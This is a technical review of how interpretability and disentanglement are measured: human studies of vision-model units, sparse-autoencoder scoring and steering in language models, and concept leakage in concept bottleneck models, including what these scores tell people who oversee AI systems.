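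The differences might also arise because some autoencoders can draw fewer kinds of picture, which gives people fewer possibilities to search and could make the task easier even if nobody understands the model. Ross and colleagues reply that people did better with the β-TCVAE that had labels, even though it reproduced digits more accurately than the one without. People also improved most consistently from the early to the late targets with the models that the researchers considered interpretable, as expected if people were learning what the controls did.

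The slider task requires a decoder and a manageable number of units. Ross and colleagues expect that dozens or hundreds of sliders would overwhelm people unless only a few mattered at a time.

### Comparing scores with what researchers see

Researchers themselves usually look at latent traversals to check a disentanglement score. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, did this for six kinds of VAE trained on computer-generated pictures, without recruiting participants. To combine five metrics, they divided each score by the highest score on that metric and added the results. β-TCVAE came first with 4.71 and DIP-VAE-II came last with 4.02. But DIP-VAE-II used the most units, and its traversals looked promising compared with those of higher-scoring models. Abdi and colleagues concluded that the metrics were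 inadequate.

Much of that ranking comes from one metric, the interventional robustness score, on which β-TCVAE scored 0.65 and DIP-VAE-II scored 0.34. DIP-VAE-II did better on the FactorVAE score, with 0.58 against 0.46. The MIG scores were also low, at 0.21 or below, which fits Abdi and colleagues' judgment from the traversals that no model was truly disentangled. Their case is therefore mainly against using the metrics to rank mediocre models. They acknowledge that they had too little time to train the models and tune their settings.

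*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with the best-scoring models. It was unclear from their traversals what the differences between their scores meant.

### Naming what a unit detects

Networks that classify photographs have no decoder, so people cannot move a slider and watch the picture change. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead compared single units with regions that people had labelled in photographs. The labels cover objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most were marked pixel by pixel.

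The method works on convolutional networks, in which each unit responds separately at every place in the image. It has four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record where each unit responds.
2. Mark the places with the strongest 0.5 per cent of the unit's responses.
3. Compare the marked area with the area labelled for each concept, such as "lamp".
4. Divide the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one of them.

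This ratio is called *intersection over union*. A unit counts as a detector of the concept with the highest ratio if that ratio exceeds 0.04. The threshold is low because the marked area is small by design, at 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a concept covered 5 per cent of all pixels, even a unit whose entire marked area lay inside the concept would reach only 0.5/5, or 0.1.

Bau and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to check the names that their automatic method gave to units. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, workers had already accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, and a second group of workers accepted 91 per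 cent of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, workers accepted 82 per cent of the human-written descriptions but only 37 per cent of the automatic names, partly because the collection that supplied the names had too few words for simple colours and textures.

The researchers then tested whether the network's own units matched concepts better than random blends of those units did. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last layer, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. But the rotation did not change the network's ability to classify images, because the next layer can undo it.

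Earlier work had claimed that individual units were no easier to interpret than random blends of units. The experiment contradicts this, at least for this network, and shows that whether a network's single units match concepts cannot be judged from its accuracy. It also supports the view that a rotation should lower a disentanglement score if people read the units one at a time. However, the workers did not judge the rotated units, so the 80 per cent figure measures only the loss of matches with human labels.

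A count of detectors also measures something different from MIG or PosDis. A unit can respond to several concepts and still count as a detector for the one it matches best, so the count doesn't require modularity. Like MIG and PosDis, the count depends on the list of labels.

### Predicting which picture activates a unit

People can also show that they understand a unit by predicting its response, which requires no list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used such a task to test 767 units from nine image models. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

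In each trial, the participant sees nine pictures that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new pictures appear between them, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest, although the models' accuracy in classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. Artificial pictures optimised to activate a unit helped people less than photographs did.

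In this version of the task, the two new pictures came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the choice slightly harder for two of the models by using pictures from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than nearly all others. Performance fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were artificial images. Units that were easy to understand at the extremes were not always easy to understand in the harder task. So people may have a good idea of what a unit responds to most strongly and still be unable to predict its ordinary behaviour. MIG and DCI, by contrast, use the unit's values across the whole range of inputs.

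#### Answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-picture task. They repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little or nothing about what activates it. People should have been right half of the time, but they were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32.

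Participants could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the two pictures. If those examples all showed corn, a picture of corn was probably the wrong choice. This helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, which distorts comparisons between them. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. But ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own.

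### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, who studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image models. Participants first saw an artificial picture and nine photographs that activated a feature, with maps of where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

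| Model | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained with labels) | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (trained with labels) | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

A location score of 50 means that the feature's activity at the clicked place equaled its average over the photograph. The agreement column gives the average similarity, according to a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

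People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest location score and the least agreement between descriptions. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can predict. Ratings of explanations have a related weakness, because a person can rate a good description highly without knowing what any unit does. In one part of *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), for example, 21 people rated, from their overall impression, how well descriptions from three models fitted an image.

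The four models trained without standard class labels were less interpretable than ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size. Performance on three image tasks did not predict interpretability, although with six models only a very strong correlation could have been significant. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions had higher location scores (rank correlation 0.91).

The scoring method doesn't seem to explain this correlation. It ranks all places in the photograph by the feature's activity. If a share p of the photograph lies below the average activity, clicks at random places would score

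75 − 50p

on average. When activity is concentrated in a small region, most places lie below the average, so p is high. With p = 0.8, random clicks would score 35. The method therefore gives random clicks lower scores for concentrated features, but people scored higher on models with such features.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people predicted it. But they compared single units within the original networks and used the two-picture task, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six models and asked people to point. Concentrated features may be especially helpful when people have to predict where a feature will be active.

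### Replacing participants with a calculation

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so others could develop automatic measures and compare them with human answers.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested an index that measures how similar the five pictures that most activate a unit are to one another. Without fitting the index to people's answers, they used the same visual similarity measure to simulate a participant in the two-picture task who always picks the new picture that most resembles one of the nine strongly activating examples. They then checked whether the simulation and the real participants made the same choices.

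The agreement reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only for early layers, which respond to simple patterns. In later layers, a unit might respond to dogs in general, and two pictures of dogs can look very different in colour and texture.

In the same paper, Klindt and colleagues connect disentanglement with interpretability more directly, using recordings of 159 neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to faces. The team that first published these recordings had also trained 400 β-VAEs on pictures of faces and compared the models' units with the neurons. Klindt and colleagues took the model that UDR ranked highest and measured each neuron's disentanglement as its strongest correlation with any unit of that model. Neurons with stronger correlations were also easier for the simulated participant to predict. But no person judged these neurons, and the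 simulation had been compared with real participants only on artificial networks, where it worked well only for early layers.

*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) also reports a positive relation between disentanglement and interpretability, for five recommendation models on four data sets. It uses the DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness, but measures interpretability with feature attribution, which calculates how much each feature contributes to a result. Again, this does not show whether people would understand the units.

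*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic measures for sparse autoencoders trained on image models. One measure uses a language model in place of participants. The language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in each part of other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

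The researchers gave 16 people the same task for two features. Most people recognised the concepts, "branches" and "water", but found it harder to predict the features' activity. Their predictions had an average correlation with the actual activity of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so a person can name a feature correctly and still predict its activity poorly.

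Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and data set, most of the automatic measures were at best moderately correlated with one another. The language-model score did not track the *monosemanticity score*, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, even though researchers had checked both against human judgements. The check of the language-model score used only 14 images and found a correlation of 0.62 with people's results (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

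## Scores and steering in language models

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, according to which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

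x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ,

where x is the list of activations, the fⱼ are the directions, and nearly all of the amounts aⱼ are 0 for any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns x into a long list of feature values, most of them 0. Its decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct x.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, where each word or word fragment (a *token*) has 2,304 activations. The SAEs turn these activations into 73,728 features. Nobody has a list of the true directions to compare these features with, so researchers can either label a few concepts and use the familiar scores, or look for a measure that needs no labels.

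### Four labelled concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The event was explained in the recent report", for example, is labelled passive, past, neutral and news. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could also make two labels, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more often in training to test whether the features would still separate them.

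The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M with several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). A ReLU SAE keeps its features sparse with a penalty on their total activity, while a Top-K SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between the activations for two sentences. For comparison, they also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use labeled examples to learn to predict a concept from the activations.

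Mueller and colleagues' version of MCC finds the best feature for each value of a concept and averages the correlations. They picked the best feature on the training sentences and measured its correlation on the test sentences, which guards against high scores that arise by chance when there are many units. Probes scored clearly higher than the SAEs until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders and Top-K SAEs scored highest among the methods that don't use labels, but Mueller and colleagues call the MCCs far from ideal.

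The DCI scores indicate why. All types of SAE had high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness, so most features tracked only one of the four concepts, while each concept was spread over many features. To count the features per concept, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. Performance levelled off at about ten features for most types of SAE but was still rising at 50 for ReLU SAEs. As in the earlier studies, the disentanglement scores do not cover properties that nobody labelled.

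### Why concepts split

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which SAEs break up a concept. In *feature splitting*, a general concept such as mathematics becomes separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. In *feature absorption*, a general feature doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not respond to "short" because a feature for that word responds instead.

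They show that the usual training goals favour both. Suppose reconstructing "short" requires 3 units of the "starts with S" direction and 4 units of a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word's meaning. Two separate features would have a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature that points in the combined direction needs only

√(3² + 4²) = 5,

and the reconstruction is just as good. A penalty on total activity therefore favours the combined feature. So does a Top-K limit, because one active feature leaves more room for others than two do. Jin and colleagues' remedy is a further penalty that compares features with similar directions across many inputs and makes it costly to spread one concept over several of them.

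Splitting lowers MIG especially sharply. Suppose half of all sentences are about science, and an SAE has one feature each for physics, biology and chemistry. Each feature is active in a third of the science sentences and nowhere else. A person could easily name all three, and DCI disentanglement would be 1. But each feature carries the same amount of information about whether a sentence is about science, about 0.19 bits, so MIG for science is 0. If the features were not equally common, the most informative one would have a small lead. With hundreds of features, even that lead would be close to 0, because no single feature carries much information about the whole concept.

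### MIG with and without supervision

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used MIG to test whether labels can prevent this fragmentation. They first trained the language model GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, so that it could answer questions about six facts, such as a person's birth city or employer. They then trained an SAE with 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved *slots*, one for each kind of fact. After a first stage without labels, training rewarded the SAE for making the right slot the most active, penalised correlation between the slots and the other features, and required each slot to help predict the answer.

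With this supervision, the SAE had a MIG of 0.173, while an SAE of the same design without it scored 0.000. On a harder task with 20 relations and two-step questions, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", the scores were 0.035 with supervision and 0.004 without.

In the unsupervised SAE, the effective number of features per concept, measured using entropy, was in the hundreds to thousands. A MIG near 0 is therefore expected, and it isn't evidence that people could not understand those features. The score may also reflect which units were compared, since Yang and colleagues describe their MIG as a score for the slots. If they scored only the units in the same positions in the unsupervised SAE, training did not connect those units to the six facts.

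The supervised scores are also surprisingly low, although in the best layer the right slot was the most active one for every test question. Six slots that were each on for only one kind of fact would have an MIG of about 0.93, if each kind counts as a yes-or-no variable. Training only required the right slot to be the strongest, so weaker activity in the others may still have carried information about the kind of fact, which would narrow the gap that MIG measures. The scores could also be low because of the normalisation. If the researchers divided by the entropy of the full six-way label instead, the maximum would be about 0.23, and with 20 relations it would be only 0.07. The drop from 0.173 to 0.035 may therefore be weak evidence of how well the slots worked.

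### Steering one feature at a time

Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a feature in their SAEs would affect only one concept, since most features tracked a single concept. To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then passed the altered activations through the rest of the model and used probes on the last layer to measure how strongly each concept was present. In one example, they steered Gemma-2-2B towards science after the words "Once upon a time", and the model continued with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder.

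*Selectivity* is the size of the change in the target concept divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. *Independence* uses the same numerator but divides by the changes that the other concepts' features cause in the target concept. The four concepts have 11 values in total, of which seven to nine belong to other concepts, depending on the target. If steering changed every value equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14. A score of 1 means the intended change is as large as all the side effects together, and the score has no upper limit.

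These are the average scores for SAEs trained with a correlation of only 0.1 between science and positive sentiment, with the best score for any feature or concept in brackets:

| SAE | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
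| Sparse shift | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

With a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so each is on average roughly 40 per cent as large as the intended effect. Steering pushed the intended concept in the right direction, but using it to make a text more scientific would often change the text's sentiment or tense as well. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 did not make this consistently worse, and average selectivity rose in four of the six cases.

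The probes are unlikely to explain the side effects, because on ordinary sentences each one detected its own concept and was at chance on the others. The researchers also tested whether features interfere with one another by steering two at once. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interactions do not explain the side effects.

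The strength of the intervention might explain some of these results. Setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations the model never encounters in normal use, and all the selectivity scores were measured this way. The experiment also covers only four concepts in simple generated sentences. Mueller and colleagues present it as a study of how steering can fail, and they leave the failure rate to larger benchmarks.

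### How a clean correlation can hide side effects

A correlation describes which features and labels occur together in ordinary text. Steering changes one feature and leaves the others as they were, which may never happen in ordinary text.

Suppose two features, A and B, are both active only in science sentences. Each feature's direction adds 1 to science, but A's also adds 0.5 to positive sentiment and B's subtracts 0.5. In a real science sentence, A and B are active together, so their effects on sentiment cancel. If science and sentiment are independent in the data, both features correlate perfectly with science and not at all with sentiment, and their DCI disentanglement is 1. But raising A alone makes the text more positive, because B does not rise with it.

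These two features would also pass the test for interactions, since their effects add up. Only completeness would be low, as it was in the experiment. Mueller and colleagues did not test whether such cancellation occurs in their SAEs, but it would fit all their results.

Another possible reason is that what activates a feature can differ in meaning from what the feature promotes. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to words about cats and, when amplified, makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues built an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. The two meanings differed in 70.7 per cent of the features for which the agent found reliable descriptions of both. When calculated from labelled inputs, MIG, DCI and MCC measure only what activates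 a feature.

Mueller and colleagues tried to allow for this by choosing features according to their estimated influence on the last layer instead of their correlation with the labels. Steering then had larger effects but was slightly less selective. Choosing features this way does not exclude those that also influence other concepts.

#### Swapping one answer for another

Yang and colleagues' experiments separate correlation from control more sharply. In their *swap test*, GPT-2 receives a question about one fact, such as where a person was born, while the researchers add the direction of another slot, such as "university", to its activations. The swap succeeds if the model names the university that this person attended. They also trained versions of the SAE without one of the parts of the supervised training:

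| Training | Right slot most active (new wordings) | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91% | 85% |
| No penalty on correlation with other features | 69% | 5% |
| No answer prediction | 17% | 72% |
| No reward for the right slot | 17% | 5% |

Guessing would pick the right slot 17 per cent of the time. Without the penalty on correlation, the slots still identified most questions but hardly controlled the answers. Without answer prediction, they identified questions no better than chance, yet swaps often worked. That version needed an intervention 50 times as strong as the complete one, so it wasn't an equally good control. Still, a score for how well units match labels would have ranked these two versions in the wrong order for anyone who wanted to steer. (The paper's abstract gives a swap success of 94.8 per cent for the complete version, but its detailed results give 84.7.)

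The gap was even larger on the two-step questions. The right slot was the most active one in every case, but only 7.86 per cent of swaps succeeded, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 per cent for the unsupervised SAE. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to changing the activations at one position in one layer, while the model works out the second answer from information at many earlier positions.

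### Scoring features without labels

For most of the 73,728 features of an SAE, no one has labelled a matching concept. *Automated interpretability* methods therefore start from the feature, as in the test on image models described earlier: one language model describes it from examples, and another uses the description to predict its activity. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways to score the result:

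- *Simulation* predicts how active the feature is at each token and correlates the predictions with the actual values.
- *Detection* asks which of several texts activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing* marks some tokens in a text and asks whether they are the ones that activate the feature.
- *Purity* measures whether the feature's strongest activity is reserved for the described concept.

These scores do not penalize splitting. The physics, biology and chemistry features in the earlier example could all get excellent scores, because each has a simple description. But the scores do not show whether the SAE also has a feature for science as a whole, or whether several features have the same description.

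#### Language models as judges

The method assumes that a language model can stand in for a human reader. *RouterInterp* (2026) tested a language model judge on descriptions of a different kind of unit, the routing decisions in models that send each input to specialised subnetworks. The judge agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other. The study was small, and finding no significant difference does not prove that the judge is as good as a person.

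Some of the language model's errors are easy for people to avoid. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues described earlier, seven of the 16 participants did better than the model on images in which the feature was not active at all.

Language models can also judge the effects of steering. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge model decided whether steered texts showed the effect it had described for a feature. It agreed with the main human annotator on 92 per cent of 191 texts, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 93 per cent. This supports the judge's reading of the texts, but the comparison did not test whether an effect was specific to the feature, and Mueller and colleagues found problems with specificity.

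Liu and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of their descriptions of how a feature's causes relate to its effects with two researchers' ratings on 40 features. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.78. But when a second language model judged the same kind of description, it made the same pass-or-fail decision as the first in only 80.4 per cent of cases. The choice of judge can therefore affect the results even when a model's ratings agree with people's on a sample.

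#### How much depends on the procedure

Even a judge who matches people can give unstable scores, because somebody has to choose the texts, the examples and the model that writes the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues varied these choices for about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured stability with the *intraclass correlation*,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

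where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature again under different conditions. An ICC of 1 means that features keep their scores, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
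| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Three of the scores hardly depend on a description's wording. They depend far more on the random draw, which has nothing to do with the feature itself. Score changes between collections of text are harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code may be clear in a collection of programs and look meaningless in Wikipedia articles. But simulation scores were also unstable between two similar collections of general web text.

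A low ICC can arise simply because the features are about equally interpretable, which leaves little variance between them. Even then, the scores don't reliably identify the best features. Two sets of ten features chosen at random from 250 share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from two different draws overlapped by about that much or less. The average over all features was much steadier and did not reveal this problem. The descriptions didn't reveal it either, because they remained similar even when their scores changed a lot.

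These choices also affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11 per cent, but the collection of texts accounted for 50 per cent. If a new type of SAE scores better on one collection and one draw, the improvement may therefore be due to that collection or draw. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores are reliable, and even a perfectly reliable score could measure something other than what people understand.

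### Trained features against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether training is needed for good scores at all. They began with artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a *cosine similarity* above 0.8 with it. (This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

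When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. One recovered only three. The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Top-K recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of features can add up to roughly the same activations, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE found the right features.

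For real language models, where the true directions are unknown, the researchers trained SAEs with a random part that training could not freely change:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps the features' directions at their random starting values.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with the starting value is at least 0.8.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

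They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four common measures:

| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, and the trained SAEs did slightly worse on the last measure, which uses interventions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

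The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest to the trained SAEs, is only partly random. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction, but turning it by 37 degrees can raise this to about 0.6. This baseline can therefore learn a great deal. Training can also adjust one half of each of the other two baselines, so none of the three shows how a completely untrained SAE would score.

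The baselines' interpretability scores may be accurate. A feature with a partly random direction may respond most strongly to texts that have something in common, and a person might describe it as accurately as the language model did. If so, an accurate description is not evidence that training discovered a concept used by the model under study. An interpretability score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a baseline scores 0.87 than when it scores 0. Korznikov and colleagues therefore want researchers to report such baselines for every new type of SAE, much as Joshi and colleagues recommend a noise baseline for MCC.

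## What a score can tell a person who oversees an AI system

A person who oversees an AI system may want to know what a unit means, notice what the list of concepts leaves out, predict how the unit will respond to new inputs, and use the unit to change the system's behaviour. MIG, DCI and MCC help with the first, because they measure how well units match labels. They don't measure the other three, and even a unit that matches its label perfectly can carry information that the label doesn't describe.

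### Knowing what a unit means

Much of the evidence comes from *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict named concepts from the input, then predict the answer from the concept units alone. A model that grades knee X-rays, for example, might have a unit for bone spurs. If the model detected spurs that weren't there, a doctor could see the mistake and correct the unit's value.

Correcting a unit's value works as expected only if the unit carries nothing else that the model uses. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of concept leakage that would mislead a clinician. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If training leads the model to store information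 about spread in the tumour-grade unit, a clinician who corrects the grade also erases that information. The recommendation then changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports strong signs of leakage in models that graded osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The researchers trained models with only one concept unit. For one concept, a predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80. A model that learned the concept and the grade together had an error of 0.44, although its answer also had to pass through that single unit. With all ten concepts, its error was 0.42, so limiting it to one unit barely raised its error.

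Margeloiu and colleagues saw much less of this when the model learned the concepts first and the grade afterwards. Even then, for nine of the ten concepts, their results show slightly lower errors than the true values allowed. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s and trained one unit to detect 4s and another to detect 5s. The correct answer was always no, so the true concept values could not show whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network used the two units to tell odd from even with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

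The units held probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences between these probabilities reflected the digit's overall shape. This case is extreme, since a unit can't learn to recognize a 4 if its training data contains none. But the same thing can happen in a well-trained unit whenever its value expresses a degree of confidence.

To detect leakage, an overseer has to compare what the unit reveals with what the true concept would reveal. Parisini and colleagues define *concepts-task leakage* for a unit ĉᵢ, its concept cᵢ and the answer y as

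CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

If the answer has 1 bit of entropy, the true concept carries 0.2 bits of information about it, and the unit carries 0.6 bits, then the leakage is 0.4. A second score, *interconcept leakage*, compares pairs of units with pairs of true concepts in a similar way.

Subtracting the true amount avoids the problem with correlated concepts, such as the type and colour of a fruit. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) had criticised disentanglement metrics for treating such correlations as faults. To compute their *oracle impurity score*, they train small networks to predict every concept from every unit, then compare the results with predictions from the true labels. Parisini and colleagues found that this score varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model. It was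 also clearly above 0 for models they treat as free of leakage, which pass on only yes-or-no values and learn the two halves separately.

Leakage and disentanglement need separate measurements. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured both in models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model's judgements instead of human labels. It found that the models often used poor concepts to give accurate answers, and that the accuracy of the concepts was not strongly related to their quality.

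### Noticing what is missing from the list

A score cannot reveal a factor that nobody listed. Suppose one unit encodes shape and another encodes colour. The colour unit is 0.1 or 0.2 for red objects and 0.8 or 0.9 for blue ones, and whether the object is large determines which of the two values it takes. If only colour and shape are labelled, MIG and DCI disentanglement are both 1, and MCC is above 0.99. PosDis falls to 0.75 because half of the colour unit's entropy is unrelated to colour, but it would fall by the same amount if the choice between the two values were random.

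Mahinpei and colleagues produced a case like this by training a model. Each example had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to decide whether at least two were true. The model had units for only two of the concepts. Someone who knew only those two could be certain of the answer when they matched, but would have to guess in the half of cases where they differed.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The two true concepts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the missing third concept. Each unit alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

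The researchers added a spare unit, hoping it would capture the missing concept. It did so only in some runs, and it sometimes carried information about the other two concepts. An overseer therefore can't assume that an unlabelled unit holds whatever the list omitted.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) offers a formula that considers all units together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

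The formula measures how much the units reveal about the answer beyond what the true concepts already reveal. In the task with three concepts, knowing the two listed concepts leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the answer, so at most half a bit can leak. An AUC of 0.999 suggests that nearly all of it did. Because the formula considers the units jointly, it can also detect information that no single unit holds, which the CTL score would miss.

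An overseer can tell from a large value that the list of concepts is incomplete, but not which concept is missing. A value of 0 doesn't rule out a missing concept. If a unit also encoded a patient's sex, and sex had no bearing on the answer in the test data, the value would not reflect it. That information could still affect a later decision that used the same units.

#### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In experiments with photographs of 200 bird species and 22 named concepts, a model without leakage identified the species with 47.6 per cent accuracy. A model with 500 unlabelled units in addition to the 22 named ones reached 73.3 per cent.

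The named units were almost equally accurate in both models, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting these units also improved the leaky model's answers, because training had penalised mistakes made when the units held the correct concept values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in the final step. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, and two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5.

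These results show that corrections can still be useful when there is leakage. They also show that an overseer can learn little from the concept scores about how much the list covers. The 26-point gain in accuracy came from information that no name on the list covers, and the named units scored nearly the same with and without it.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would be less accurate and explain no more. This is a good argument for bird identification, but it is weaker where a hidden reason could itself be the problem, for example if a medical model relied on which hospital took the X-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general weakness of neural networks.

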